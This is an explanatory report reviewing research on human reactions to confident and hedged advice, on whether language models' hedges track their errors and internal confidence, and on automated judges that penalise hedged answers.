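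In the model, checking an expert's answer against what later happens is never enough by itself to make experts honest. An expert who guesses wrong reveals only that they didn't know the answer, which admitting ignorance would also have revealed. The wrong guess isn't further evidence of incompetence, because competent and incompetent experts who don't know the answer face the same prospects and are assumed to behave alike. An expert who guesses right appears to have known the answer. Guessing is therefore never worse for an expert's reputation than admitting ignorance, and it is sometimes better.

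An invented example shows how tempting it is for an expert to guess rather than admit ignorance. Suppose there are 100 competent and 100 incompetent experts, half the questions are answerable, and each question has two possible answers. Only competent experts with an answerable question know the answer, so 50 experts know it and 150 don't. Of those 150, 50 are competent, so an expert who admits ignorance has a one-in-three chance of being competent. If all 150 guess instead, 75 will be right by luck. Together with the 50 who knew, that makes 125 experts with right answers, 60% of whom are competent. An expert who guesses wrong still has a one-in-three chance of being competent, the same as one who admits ignorance.

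Backus and Little propose checking whether the question was answerable. A competent expert who found nothing expects the check to show that nobody could have known, so admitting ignorance is safe. Bluffing is risky, because a confident answer to an unanswerable question shows that the expert was pretending to know. Incompetent experts can be exposed either way, by an admission if the question was answerable or by a bluff if it wasn't. With the figures above, they would bluff half the time. If the decision maker also checks the answer, bluffing gains them nothing over admitting ignorance.

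Backus and Little wrote about policy advice, but anyone who marks answers against a key is like their decision maker who checks only the answer. Their model explains why the table's second row is the only one in which a hedge favours the expert. A reader can give an expert credit for hedging on a hard question only after finding out that the question was hard. The result depends on experts caring mainly about looking competent. An expert who would suffer from a bad decision has a separate reason to admit ignorance.

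### How people judge confident advisers and witnesses

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving more extreme probabilities than the results justified. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. The two experiments that tested whether an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought the adviser was found that it did.

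Those experiments concern only how confidence affects influence. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The persuasive power of knowledge*, note that earlier work had not tested the full sequence, in which people who know they are right are confident and their confidence makes them persuasive. They tested it with pairs who had to identify a target together and shared a financial interest in getting it right. Neither partner could gain by bluffing, so confidence was more likely to reflect knowledge than when an adviser is selling something.

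People revise their view of a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and the other with doubts. According to the British Psychological Society's description, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. They found the unsure witness more credible after learning that both had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. The mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, but only the confident witness had been sure of a false memory.

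Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded from two more experiments with rival witnesses that people assume confidence indicates accuracy until they see evidence of how the two are related. They call speakers well calibrated if they are confident when right and unsure when wrong, which is closer to what scoring theorists call discrimination. The ability to use such evidence seems to develop with age. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, by Tenney and others, reports four experiments in which both adults and children aged five and six considered confidence and accuracy, but only the adults discredited informants whose confidence poorly predicted their accuracy.

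Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when people can't easily find out whether an adviser was right. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with a chance to win money for accuracy. They could revise each estimate after hearing from a fictional adviser who was said to have seen a full-length picture. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure of a ten-pound range, and unsure ones about 30% sure. Some advisers gave the correct range for five photographs in a row, and others missed it by at least 20 pounds on all five.

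In the first study, the 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. They then judged five more without learning the true weights. The advice for these was always correct and came without a confidence figure. At the end, participants rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Accurate advisers scored 4.00 if they had been confident and 3.67 if they had been unsure, while inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if unsure. Confidence helped accurate advisers slightly and hurt inaccurate ones by a larger amount. It had no reliable effect on how far participants moved their own estimates towards the advice, but the adviser's accuracy on the first five photographs did. Participants moved 84% of the way towards advisers who had been accurate and 54% of the way towards those who had not.

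The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could see the results. Those who received no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards an unsure adviser's, whether or not the advice was right. They also rated confident advisers as more credible than unsure ones, at 3.54 against 3.20. People who could see the results rated confident, accurate advisers much higher, at 4.41, so participants without feedback did not take confidence fully at face value when they rated credibility. They were less cautious in their estimates, following a confident, accurate adviser about as closely as people with feedback did.

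A third group in that study could buy feedback on the adviser's accuracy for one lottery ticket per photograph, when the most they could win on a photograph was two. They bought it only 22% of the time. Of the people with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser. People who never bought feedback moved their estimates 83% of the way toward a confident adviser's and 42% of the way toward an unsure one's, while those who did buy it moved 67% and 68% of the way. Sah and colleagues caution that participants chose for themselves whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Nearly all the participants were students. The study's advisers were also right or wrong five times running, which real advisers seldom are, and this made the accurate and inaccurate ones unusually easy to tell apart when feedback was free.

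Checking unsure advisers more often makes sense if confidence tracks accuracy. In these experiments it didn't, and the people with the most misleading advisers were among the least likely to notice they were being misled.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

A speaker can express uncertainty about themselves or about the matter in question, and listeners respond to the two differently. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches. Participants rated advisers who began with "I am not sure but" lower than confident ones, but they did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one result "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to pick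 the one whose advice included the uncertainty.

According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that participants disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably". This matters for chat assistants because "probably" and "I'm not sure, but" are more common in ordinary conversation than ranges and percentages. The wording of extreme confidence matters too, as the title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) indicates.

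Gaertig and Simmons's results seem to conflict with those of Price and Stone, whose students preferred the more extreme of two advisers when both gave probabilities. One possible explanation, which Sah and colleagues take from Keren and Teigen, is that extreme probabilities separate the options more sharply on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a stock will rise. Tolerance for uncertain advice may also depend on whether anyone knows the answer. A probability is the best any adviser can offer about next week's match, but a listener might be less forgiving of "there is a 60% chance that the war began in 1756", since historians know when it began.

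Some evidence suggested that experts could gain from showing doubt. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, found that non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, and experts when they sounded less certain. They attributed this to incongruity, since people don't expect an expert to be unsure and the surprise makes them pay attention. Tormala told Murphy (2010), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that the doubts that helped were minor.

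The finding has not held up well. *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion* (Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants. Certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52). For non-experts the effect was 0.10, and the interval included zero. If anything, expressing doubt made experts slightly less persuasive.

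In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) measured how reflective participants were with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation gave good grounds for certainty. Forecasters who made several predictions also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if it was lower on average. Participants were right to notice this variation, because an expert can tell easy questions from hard ones. But variation is a good sign only when the doubts fall on the hard questions, as the example of the two people with one hedge each showed.

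People can also prefer a precise answer that they know is wrong. In a study from Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: "140–150" and "50–300". The researchers told them that the correct number was 159. Although only the second estimate contained that number, 90% preferred the first. Yaniv and Foster explain the preference as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They add that a listener notices at once how informative an estimate is but may not learn until much later whether it was accurate.

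The study shows that people dislike answers too broad to use, but it doesn't show that they prefer bluffs to hedges. The middle of the narrow range, 145, is 14 away from the truth, and the middle of the broad one, 175, is 16 away, so anyone who read the ranges as best guesses had a reason to prefer the narrow one. A hedge also doesn't have to be vague, as the range from 50 to 300 is. "About 145, I think" expresses uncertainty and still gives a specific number.

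### When confidence is a fair cue

Readers can judge an answerer's competence from its confidence only if the answerer can tell what it knows and words its answers accordingly. Whether language models do this has to be measured, and experience with people is a poor guide to it.

Bluffing also has to carry a penalty. The witness who was confidently wrong lost credibility, and a consultant may lose a client for the same mistake. A chatbot loses nothing within a conversation when a confident answer is wrong. Its developer may lose customers, but only if enough of them notice the errors and trace them to the model, and even then the loss affects how answers are worded only through later training.

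To interpret a hedge, the reader has to know roughly how hard the question was, because the same hedge pointed to a novice on an easy question and to an expert on a hard one. Users can sometimes judge this. For example, anyone can guess that reference books give the starting date of a famous war. But people often ask chatbots about subjects they know little about, and may not know whether a specialist would find the question trivial or impossible.

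A user with one answer and nothing at hand to check it against also lacks feedback, much like the participants in Sah and colleagues' study who received none and whose estimates followed the adviser's confidence regardless of accuracy. The user could look the answer up, but results from the group that had to pay for feedback suggest that people are least inclined to do so when the answer sounds sure.

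Finally, readers can infer competence from a hedge only if they are unsure who is answering. A stranger might be an expert or a novice, and a hedge can shift the odds between the two. Someone who has opened a particular chat assistant already knows which model is answering, so one more hedge should hardly change their view of its general ability. The hedge can still help them judge that particular answer if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

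A model's track record is easier to collect than a human adviser's. A tester can ask the same model thousands of questions and include some that nobody could answer, which amounts to the check that Backus and Little recommend.

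## Whether language models hedge where they are wrong

A language model's hedges deserve attention only if its hedged answers are wrong more often than its other answers. Testers can check this by comparing the error rates of the two groups.

A model's hedges can fail to track its errors for two reasons. Its internal confidence may be as high when it is wrong as when it is right, so even honest wording won't help. Or its internal confidence may drop on wrong answers while its wording stays the same, so the reader gets no warning. Researchers therefore check both calibration, which is how well confidence matches the facts, and faithfulness, which is how well wording matches internal confidence. A model that is internally certain that the Seven Years' War began in 1760, and states that year flatly, is faithful but wrong.

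### How researchers measure hedging

The most direct way to measure hedging is to ask a model ordinary questions without mentioning confidence, and have people mark which answers contain a hedge. This records what users see, but the result depends on which words those people count as hedges. Researchers can also tell the model to hedge when it is unsure, or to give a percentage for its confidence in each answer. Either instruction may lead the model to express doubt that it would otherwise have left out.

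Internal confidence is harder to measure. One way is to ask the same question many times with some randomness in the model's output. If nine of ten replies give 1756, the estimated confidence in 1756 is 0.9. This works on any chatbot, but it measures consistency, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. Researchers with access to a model's workings can instead read the probability it assigns to each possible next word. That works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, a low probability may mean only that the model could have phrased the same answer differently.

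### Hedges that nobody asked for

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models hedge without being prompted to. The study was published in November 2026 and uses answers from 30 and 31 May. It covers five models with publicly available weights: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention confidence.

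The researchers used 142 factual questions, 78 of them on general knowledge. The other 64 were specialist questions on clinical knowledge and law or came from TruthfulQA, a set designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each question had two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and the expected answer stayed the same.

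Two raters sorted the answers by wording. "Hedged" answers contained phrases such as "I think" or "might", and "assertive" ones contained words such as "definitely". Everything else was "qualified", which included plain statements and answers containing "likely" or "generally". Some answers that the researchers counted as unhedged therefore contained a mild hedge. The raters agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They re-read the definitions and scored the wording again, then agreed on every answer that both had marked. A separate check showed that the raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers reclassified 247 replies as abstentions before the analysis.

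That left 1,169 attempted answers, about 44% of them wrong. The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The published rates work out to roughly these counts:

| Wording | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The pattern also held on complete questions alone, where the models hedged on 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones. When a detail was missing, they asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. The guesses were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for answers to complete questions. Yet the models hedged on only 27.3% of the wrong guesses, which was not reliably different from the 22.3% for wrong answers to complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 guesses stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing, as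 a person might by replying "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache."

Gemma 4 31B hedged on 39% of its wrong answers, about twice the rate of the older Gemma 3 27B (19%), while Nemotron 3 Super hedged on 17.5%. A model that hedges more on everything will also hedge more on its errors, so these figures don't show that Gemma 4's hedges are better placed.

### Why a real difference can be a weak guide

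The difference between 24.7% and 11.1% is unlikely to be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between questions and between models, Sadi and colleagues estimate that the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times higher on a wrong answer (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93). However, the AUROC was only 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

To see how both can be true, imagine drawing one wrong and one right answer at random and using the hedges to guess which is wrong. In about 22% of such pairs, only the wrong answer is hedged, so the guess succeeds. In about 8%, only the right answer is hedged, so the guess fails. In the other 70%, both answers are hedged or neither is, so the reader has to guess at random. The success rate is 22% plus half of 70%, or 57%. The published figure is slightly lower because it uses all three levels of wording.

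The hedges are a weak guide to errors mainly because they are rare. A user who checked the 200 hedged answers would find 128 errors, compared with about 89 in 200 answers picked at random, but would miss the other 390, three quarters of the total. In the Brier score, the hedges' resolution cancels about 3% of the base variance, compared with 29% for answerer C's well-placed doubts in the earlier example of four people taking the same test.

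Overall, 44% of these answers are wrong, compared with 64% of those with a hedge and 40% of those without one. A hedge from these models is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but users have little reason to skip checking just because an answer has no hedge.

The study's limits affect how widely these numbers apply. All the questions were in English, none of the models were commercial, and 14 questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. Many of the questions were hard for these models, and the share of hedged answers that are wrong would be lower on an easier set.

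### Chatbots in public use

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then marked the replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But the answers repeatedly claimed too much. Some presented outdated information as current, and others gave rules for one of the UK's four nations as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot answered the same question inconsistently over time. A user who asks once and gets an unqualified answer can't see that it might change, although asking repeatedly would reveal this.

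Adding a hedge would have fixed only some of these answers. "This may have changed" is a useful warning on an old figure. But "I think this rule applies" helps a reader in Scotland much less than naming the nations the rule covers. Without that condition, the answer is wrong or incomplete.

Full Fact grades how well an answer communicates uncertainty as part of "transparency", along with whether it cites good sources, acknowledges limitations and separates fact from opinion. Its findings are evidence that overconfident answers reach the public, but they don't include error rates for hedged and plain answers to compare with those of Sadi and colleagues.

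### Whether the words match internal confidence

A model's hedges might be consistent with its internal confidence even if people misread them. For example, a model could use "perhaps" for its surest answers, and a reader who knew this could interpret it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. The prompt invited hedges by telling the models to use at most one per sentence when unsure.

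The researchers estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by collecting more answers to the same question and having another model count how many contradicted the sentence. They then averaged these estimates across all the sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think". If the average was 0.7, they took 0.7 as the meaning of "I think" for that model on that set of questions.

These meanings were fairly stable within a set. On new questions from the same set, the confidence they implied differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On questions from a different set, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. This was partly because the meanings shifted with difficulty. For GPT-5 and several other models, a phrase tended to go with higher internal confidence on sets where the model was more accurate.

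The phrases also differed little in meaning. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of the phrases' values was 16% of their average, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 8%. Most models' rankings of their phrases looked consistent across sets largely because they included "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models distinguished hedging from not hedging fairly dependably, but they did not dependably distinguish "probably" from "possibly". A grader therefore has more reason to treat their hedges as a yes-or-no signal than to convert each phrase into its own probability.

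Prompting did not solve the problem. When researchers told each of four models that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty, its phrases became even more alike.

Reasoning models are harder to assess because their wording changes over a long chain of reasoning. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored how decisive each reasoning step sounded and compared this with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The estimates were based on word probabilities, the model's internal activity, and whether the model produced a consistent step when it was rerun from the same point.

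Over whole pieces of working, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the confidence estimate from word probabilities but only 0.10 with the estimate from repeated sampling. The higher correlation is weaker evidence of faithful hedging than it appears, since word probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording itself. A claim that a model's hedges are faithful therefore means little unless the measure is specified. Prompts asking for faithful wording made the models' answers more accurate but barely changed how well the wording matched internal confidence.

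### What "very likely" means when a model writes it

People and models may also attach different probabilities to the same phrase. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on psychological studies going back to 1967 to collect the probabilities that people give to 115 phrases. They then had models answer questions using phrases of this kind, and used the human values to predict which answers were wrong. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that answers with phrases people read as more confident tended to be wrong slightly more often.

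The researchers next fitted new values for each model, choosing those that best predicted which of its answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and the value for "almost certain" was 0.677, compared with 0.92. The value for "I think" was 0.710, slightly above the human figure of 0.630. By these values, GPT-4o was more likely to be right when it said "I think" than when it said "very likely".

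The order of these values is more believable than their size. "Likely" received a value of exactly 0, which probably doesn't mean that every answer containing it was wrong. All the published GPT-4o values are whole multiples of 1/31, as positions in a ranking would be. The values come from one set of questions and a model released in 2024, so they don't establish what these words mean when chatbots in general use them.

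Fitting the values made the hedges more useful. On GPT-4o's school mathematics answers, the AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. In six other tests, on three models and three sets of questions, it ranged from 0.573 to 0.717. These results are all higher than the 0.56 for unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence*, though the models and questions were different. The method required a few hundred marked answers and a prompt that asked for hedges, neither of which an ordinary user has.

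A more recent model, GPT-5.4, uses hedging phrases much more accurately when it is given the probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods and cancer. Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities, and the model had to choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time it was given the same input. On average, the forecast probability was 0.08 from the midpoint of the range that experts assign to the chosen phrase, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the other models in this comparison. So if GPT-5.4 hedges in the wrong places in ordinary answers, the reason is probably not that it matches phrases such as "very likely" to the wrong probabilities.

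The models also had to describe how certain each forecast was. A 70% chance of flooding may rest on a lot of evidence or very little, and the spread of the 100 probabilities showed which. Every model used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the spread. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 out of 1, or 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured the spread differently. Giving the models the exact figures instead of the list did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

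GPT-5.4 is the newest commercial model in these studies, and newer models have since surpassed it. The studies do not show whether those models are better at hedging where they are wrong.

### Asking for a percentage

Asking a model for a percentage gives every answer a figure, whereas unprompted hedges left 70% of the pairs above tied. But requested percentages performed poorly in tests by Terranova and colleagues, who compared four signals of confidence in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages.

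The best-calibrated signal was the probability that the model gave to each option, followed by agreement between repeated answers. Hedges came third, after the researchers used human ratings to convert them into ranges of probability. Stated percentages came last, and the models tended to give multiples of five such as 25%, 50% and 75%. This ranking fits the earlier finding that a probe of reasoning models' internal activity indicated errors better than their stated confidence did. The models have some information about their errors but lose part of it when they express it.

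Asking for a hedge also changed the models' internal signal, the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. Under an ordinary prompt, these probabilities differed from the models' actual accuracy by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.28 when the prompt asked for hedged answers and gave examples of them. The confidence a tester elicits from a model may therefore differ from the confidence behind its ordinary answers.

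The ranking may not hold for free-text answers. In a smaller test without answer options, hedges did slightly better than word probabilities (average gaps of 0.49 and 0.54), but both did very poorly. The AUROC figures from *Wrong with Confidence* and from Duan and colleagues measure discrimination, so they aren't directly comparable with these gaps.

Calibration was best in English of the seven languages. The difference was statistically significant for German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, but not for French. Lower accuracy in those five languages did not fully explain these differences. A model's track record in English is therefore an unreliable guide to its confidence in Japanese, and Japanese readers' different interpretations of hedges make it less reliable still.

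### Where models are too sure and where they are not sure enough

A model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones if its wording changes less than its accuracy. Gani and colleagues' results for two open reasoning models from 2025 show this pattern. Decisiveness measures how sure the wording would sound to a person, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question set | DeepSeek-R1-8B: right | Decisiveness | QwQ-32B: right | Decisiveness |
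|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (olympiad mathematics) | 63% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
| MuSR (multi-step puzzles) | 64% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.54 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 40% | 0.74 | 47% | 0.68 |
| HLE (expert questions in many fields) | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B was about as decisive on HLE, where it was nearly always wrong, as on LegalBench, where it was right three times in four. Both it and QwQ-32B sounded far too sure on HLE. On LegalBench, both were right more often than their wording suggested, and QwQ-32B was also underconfident on olympiad mathematics. The comparison is loose because decisiveness is averaged over the working, and a model can write a step confidently without being sure of the final answer. But changing the scale would not alter the main pattern, which is that each model's accuracy varied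 by about 70 percentage points or more across the five sets, while its decisiveness varied by about 0.2.

When asked to give their confidence as a percentage, models in Terranova and colleagues' study also often overstated it, but they sometimes gave less than 25% confidence to an answer chosen from four options, when a random guess would be right 25% of the time. In an earlier study by Harsha and others (2023), cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, models' confidence in their own explanations averaged 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality.

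### Hedges on answers that are nearly always right

Hedging too much can make the signal as useless as hedging too little, and easy questions make the problem worse. Suppose a model hedges at the rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, but its questions are so easy that it gets 95% of them right. In 1,000 answers, it will hedge on about 12 of the 50 wrong ones and 105 of the 950 right ones. A user who looks up every hedged answer will find an error only about one time in ten. The AUROC will be the same as on harder questions, because it doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong.

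Some kinds of training can make a model sound less sure without a matching drop in its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions trained further on long worked solutions in mathematics and science. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while two estimates of its internal confidence rose slightly. The decisiveness of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one estimate rose slightly and the other fell from 0.91 to 0.82. The retrained versions' working contained more hesitation, self-questioning and correction. Phrases such as "wait, that may be wrong" may therefore be a habit copied from the worked solutions, and they are not proof that the model doubts its answer.

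Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that some of the middling language they observed may reflect appropriate restraint on subjects such as cancer and floods. But restraint that depends on the subject rather than the chance of error doesn't help readers find the wrong answers.

A test can miss excessive hedging if it reports only the share of wrong answers that were hedged. A model that began every answer with "I'm not sure" would score 100% on that measure. Testers also need to report the share of right answers that were hedged, and to include questions the model almost never gets wrong, because needless hedges are easiest to see there.

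## How automated judges treat hedged answers

A model gains nothing in testing from a well-placed hedge if an automated judge marks the answer down for it. Failure rates alone can't show whether judges do this, because hedged answers tend to be wrong more often than plain ones, and a judge that fails more of them may be marking correctly.

Auditors test how a hedge affects a judge by holding the answer's content fixed. They take an answer they already know to be right or wrong, ask the judge for a verdict, add only a hedge, and ask again. If the verdict changes, the cause must be the hedge or the judge's inconsistency. Auditors count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately, because the two can cancel out in an average.

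### Marking one answer against a key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called EMBER. Its single-grading part uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. People marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of every answer, one with a hedge and one with a strengthener, and people checked the wording. The hedges were the 20 that language models produced most often in an earlier study, each used in proportion to how common it was there.

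Five models acted as judges. Each saw the question, the reference answer and one version of the answer, and had to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. These are the results for GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong:

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Right answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong answers rejected: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
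| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

The GPT-4-turbo row corrects the paper's main table, which seems to have swapped this judge's figures for right and wrong answers. When the paper's separate results for its two question sets are combined, the share of right answers the judge accepted fell from 91.7% to 88.5% when they were hedged. The main table instead shows a slight rise, and the paper's text treats GPT-4-turbo as an exception.

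All five judges accepted fewer right answers and rejected more wrong ones when the answers were hedged. The hedge made them more likely to reply "No" whether the answer was right or wrong, so rejecting more wrong answers doesn't mean they were marking more carefully. Llama-3-8B was the most extreme, accepting more than half of the unhedged wrong answers and rejecting more than half of the hedged right ones.

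GPT-4's real accuracy on these questions was 84.4%. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o as judge would score the plain answers at about 81% and the hedged ones at about 64%. A developer who compared the two scores would conclude that the hedging model was much less accurate, although the answers were the same.

The penalties were smaller on Bing's answers, where GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers fell from 88.9% to 82.3%. In single grading, GPT-4o penalised hedged right answers more than the older GPT-3.5-turbo did, although Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better with hedges. Strengtheners mattered less, lowering acceptance of GPT-4's right answers by 0.3 to 4.9 percentage points, so these judges did best with plain answers and were not rewarding displays of confidence.

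### How people marked the same answers

Nine people, also given an answer key, marked 100 of the EMBER answers. Three saw the plain versions, three the strengthened ones and three the hedged ones. Their verdicts were correct 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% of the time, respectively.

With only 300 verdicts for each version, the study could have missed a real difference of four or five points. It also reports one accuracy figure for right and wrong answers together. A habit of rejecting hedged answers would lower accuracy on right answers and raise it on wrong ones, so the two effects could partly cancel out. The graders agreed with each other somewhat less on hedged answers (kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.79 on plain ones). But on the full set of 2,000, GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by about 10 points when the answers carried hedges, and the study would probably have detected a fall that large among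 the human graders. People seem able to ignore a hedge when their only task is to check an answer against a key.

### Choosing between a right answer and a wrong one

EMBER also contains 823 pairs of replies, one right and one wrong, to requests such as "Convert 5 seconds to milliseconds". The judges had no answer key for these, and the prompt did not allow ties. Lee and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first.

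GPT-4o chose the right reply 93.3% of the time when neither reply was hedged, 88.3% when only the right one was, and 96.2% when only the wrong one was. The figures for Llama-3-8B were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%, so it did worse than random guessing when only the right reply was hedged.

When both replies were hedged, every judge's accuracy stayed within four points of its accuracy on plain pairs. Adding the hedges still changed 22% of Llama-3-8B's verdicts, but nearly as many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

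In a separate comparison, Llama-3-70B chose between answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, and this time both answers could be right or both wrong. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons with plain answers, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone. This drop of about 36 points is more than twice the 16.5 points that the same judge lost on pairs with only one correct answer. A likely reason is that in many of these comparisons neither answer was more correct, so the judge had little besides style to compare.

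### When both answers are right

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested how an automated judge treats hedged answers. Their test set, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 5,120 items built from 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in a plain version and a version with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably". The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was given the reference answer in both single and pairwise grading.

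A pilot with five questions seemed to confirm EMBER's result. In single grading, the judge accepted 19 of the 20 right answers in plain wording but only 12 of the 20 with hedges. When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that some Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge might have misunderstood them. They rewrote the templates and expanded the set to 320 questions. The judge then accepted 99.84% of the right answers in plain wording and 99.92% of those with hedges. It made only ten errors in the whole set, seven of them because the answer key listed "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

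The new wording is the most likely reason the penalty disappeared. But the questions changed too, and the pilot had only five, so one or two odd ones could have made a large difference.

In pairwise grading, the prompt asked for the more correct answer and allowed a tie. Datta and Baitalik randomised the order of the answers.

| Pair | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
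| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, plain answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

A hedge almost never made this judge choose a wrong answer over a right one. But when both answers were right, it nearly always chose the unhedged one, even though it had accepted almost all the hedged answers when grading them individually. It could have declared a tie, as it did for 89% of the pairs in which both answers were wrong.

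Datta and Baitalik suggest that a plain answer looks more like the short reference answer. If the reference answer is "the Moon", then "It is the Moon" is a closer match than "I think it is the Moon". This could also explain the many ties between wrong answers, since neither matches the reference answer.

### Why the two audits disagree

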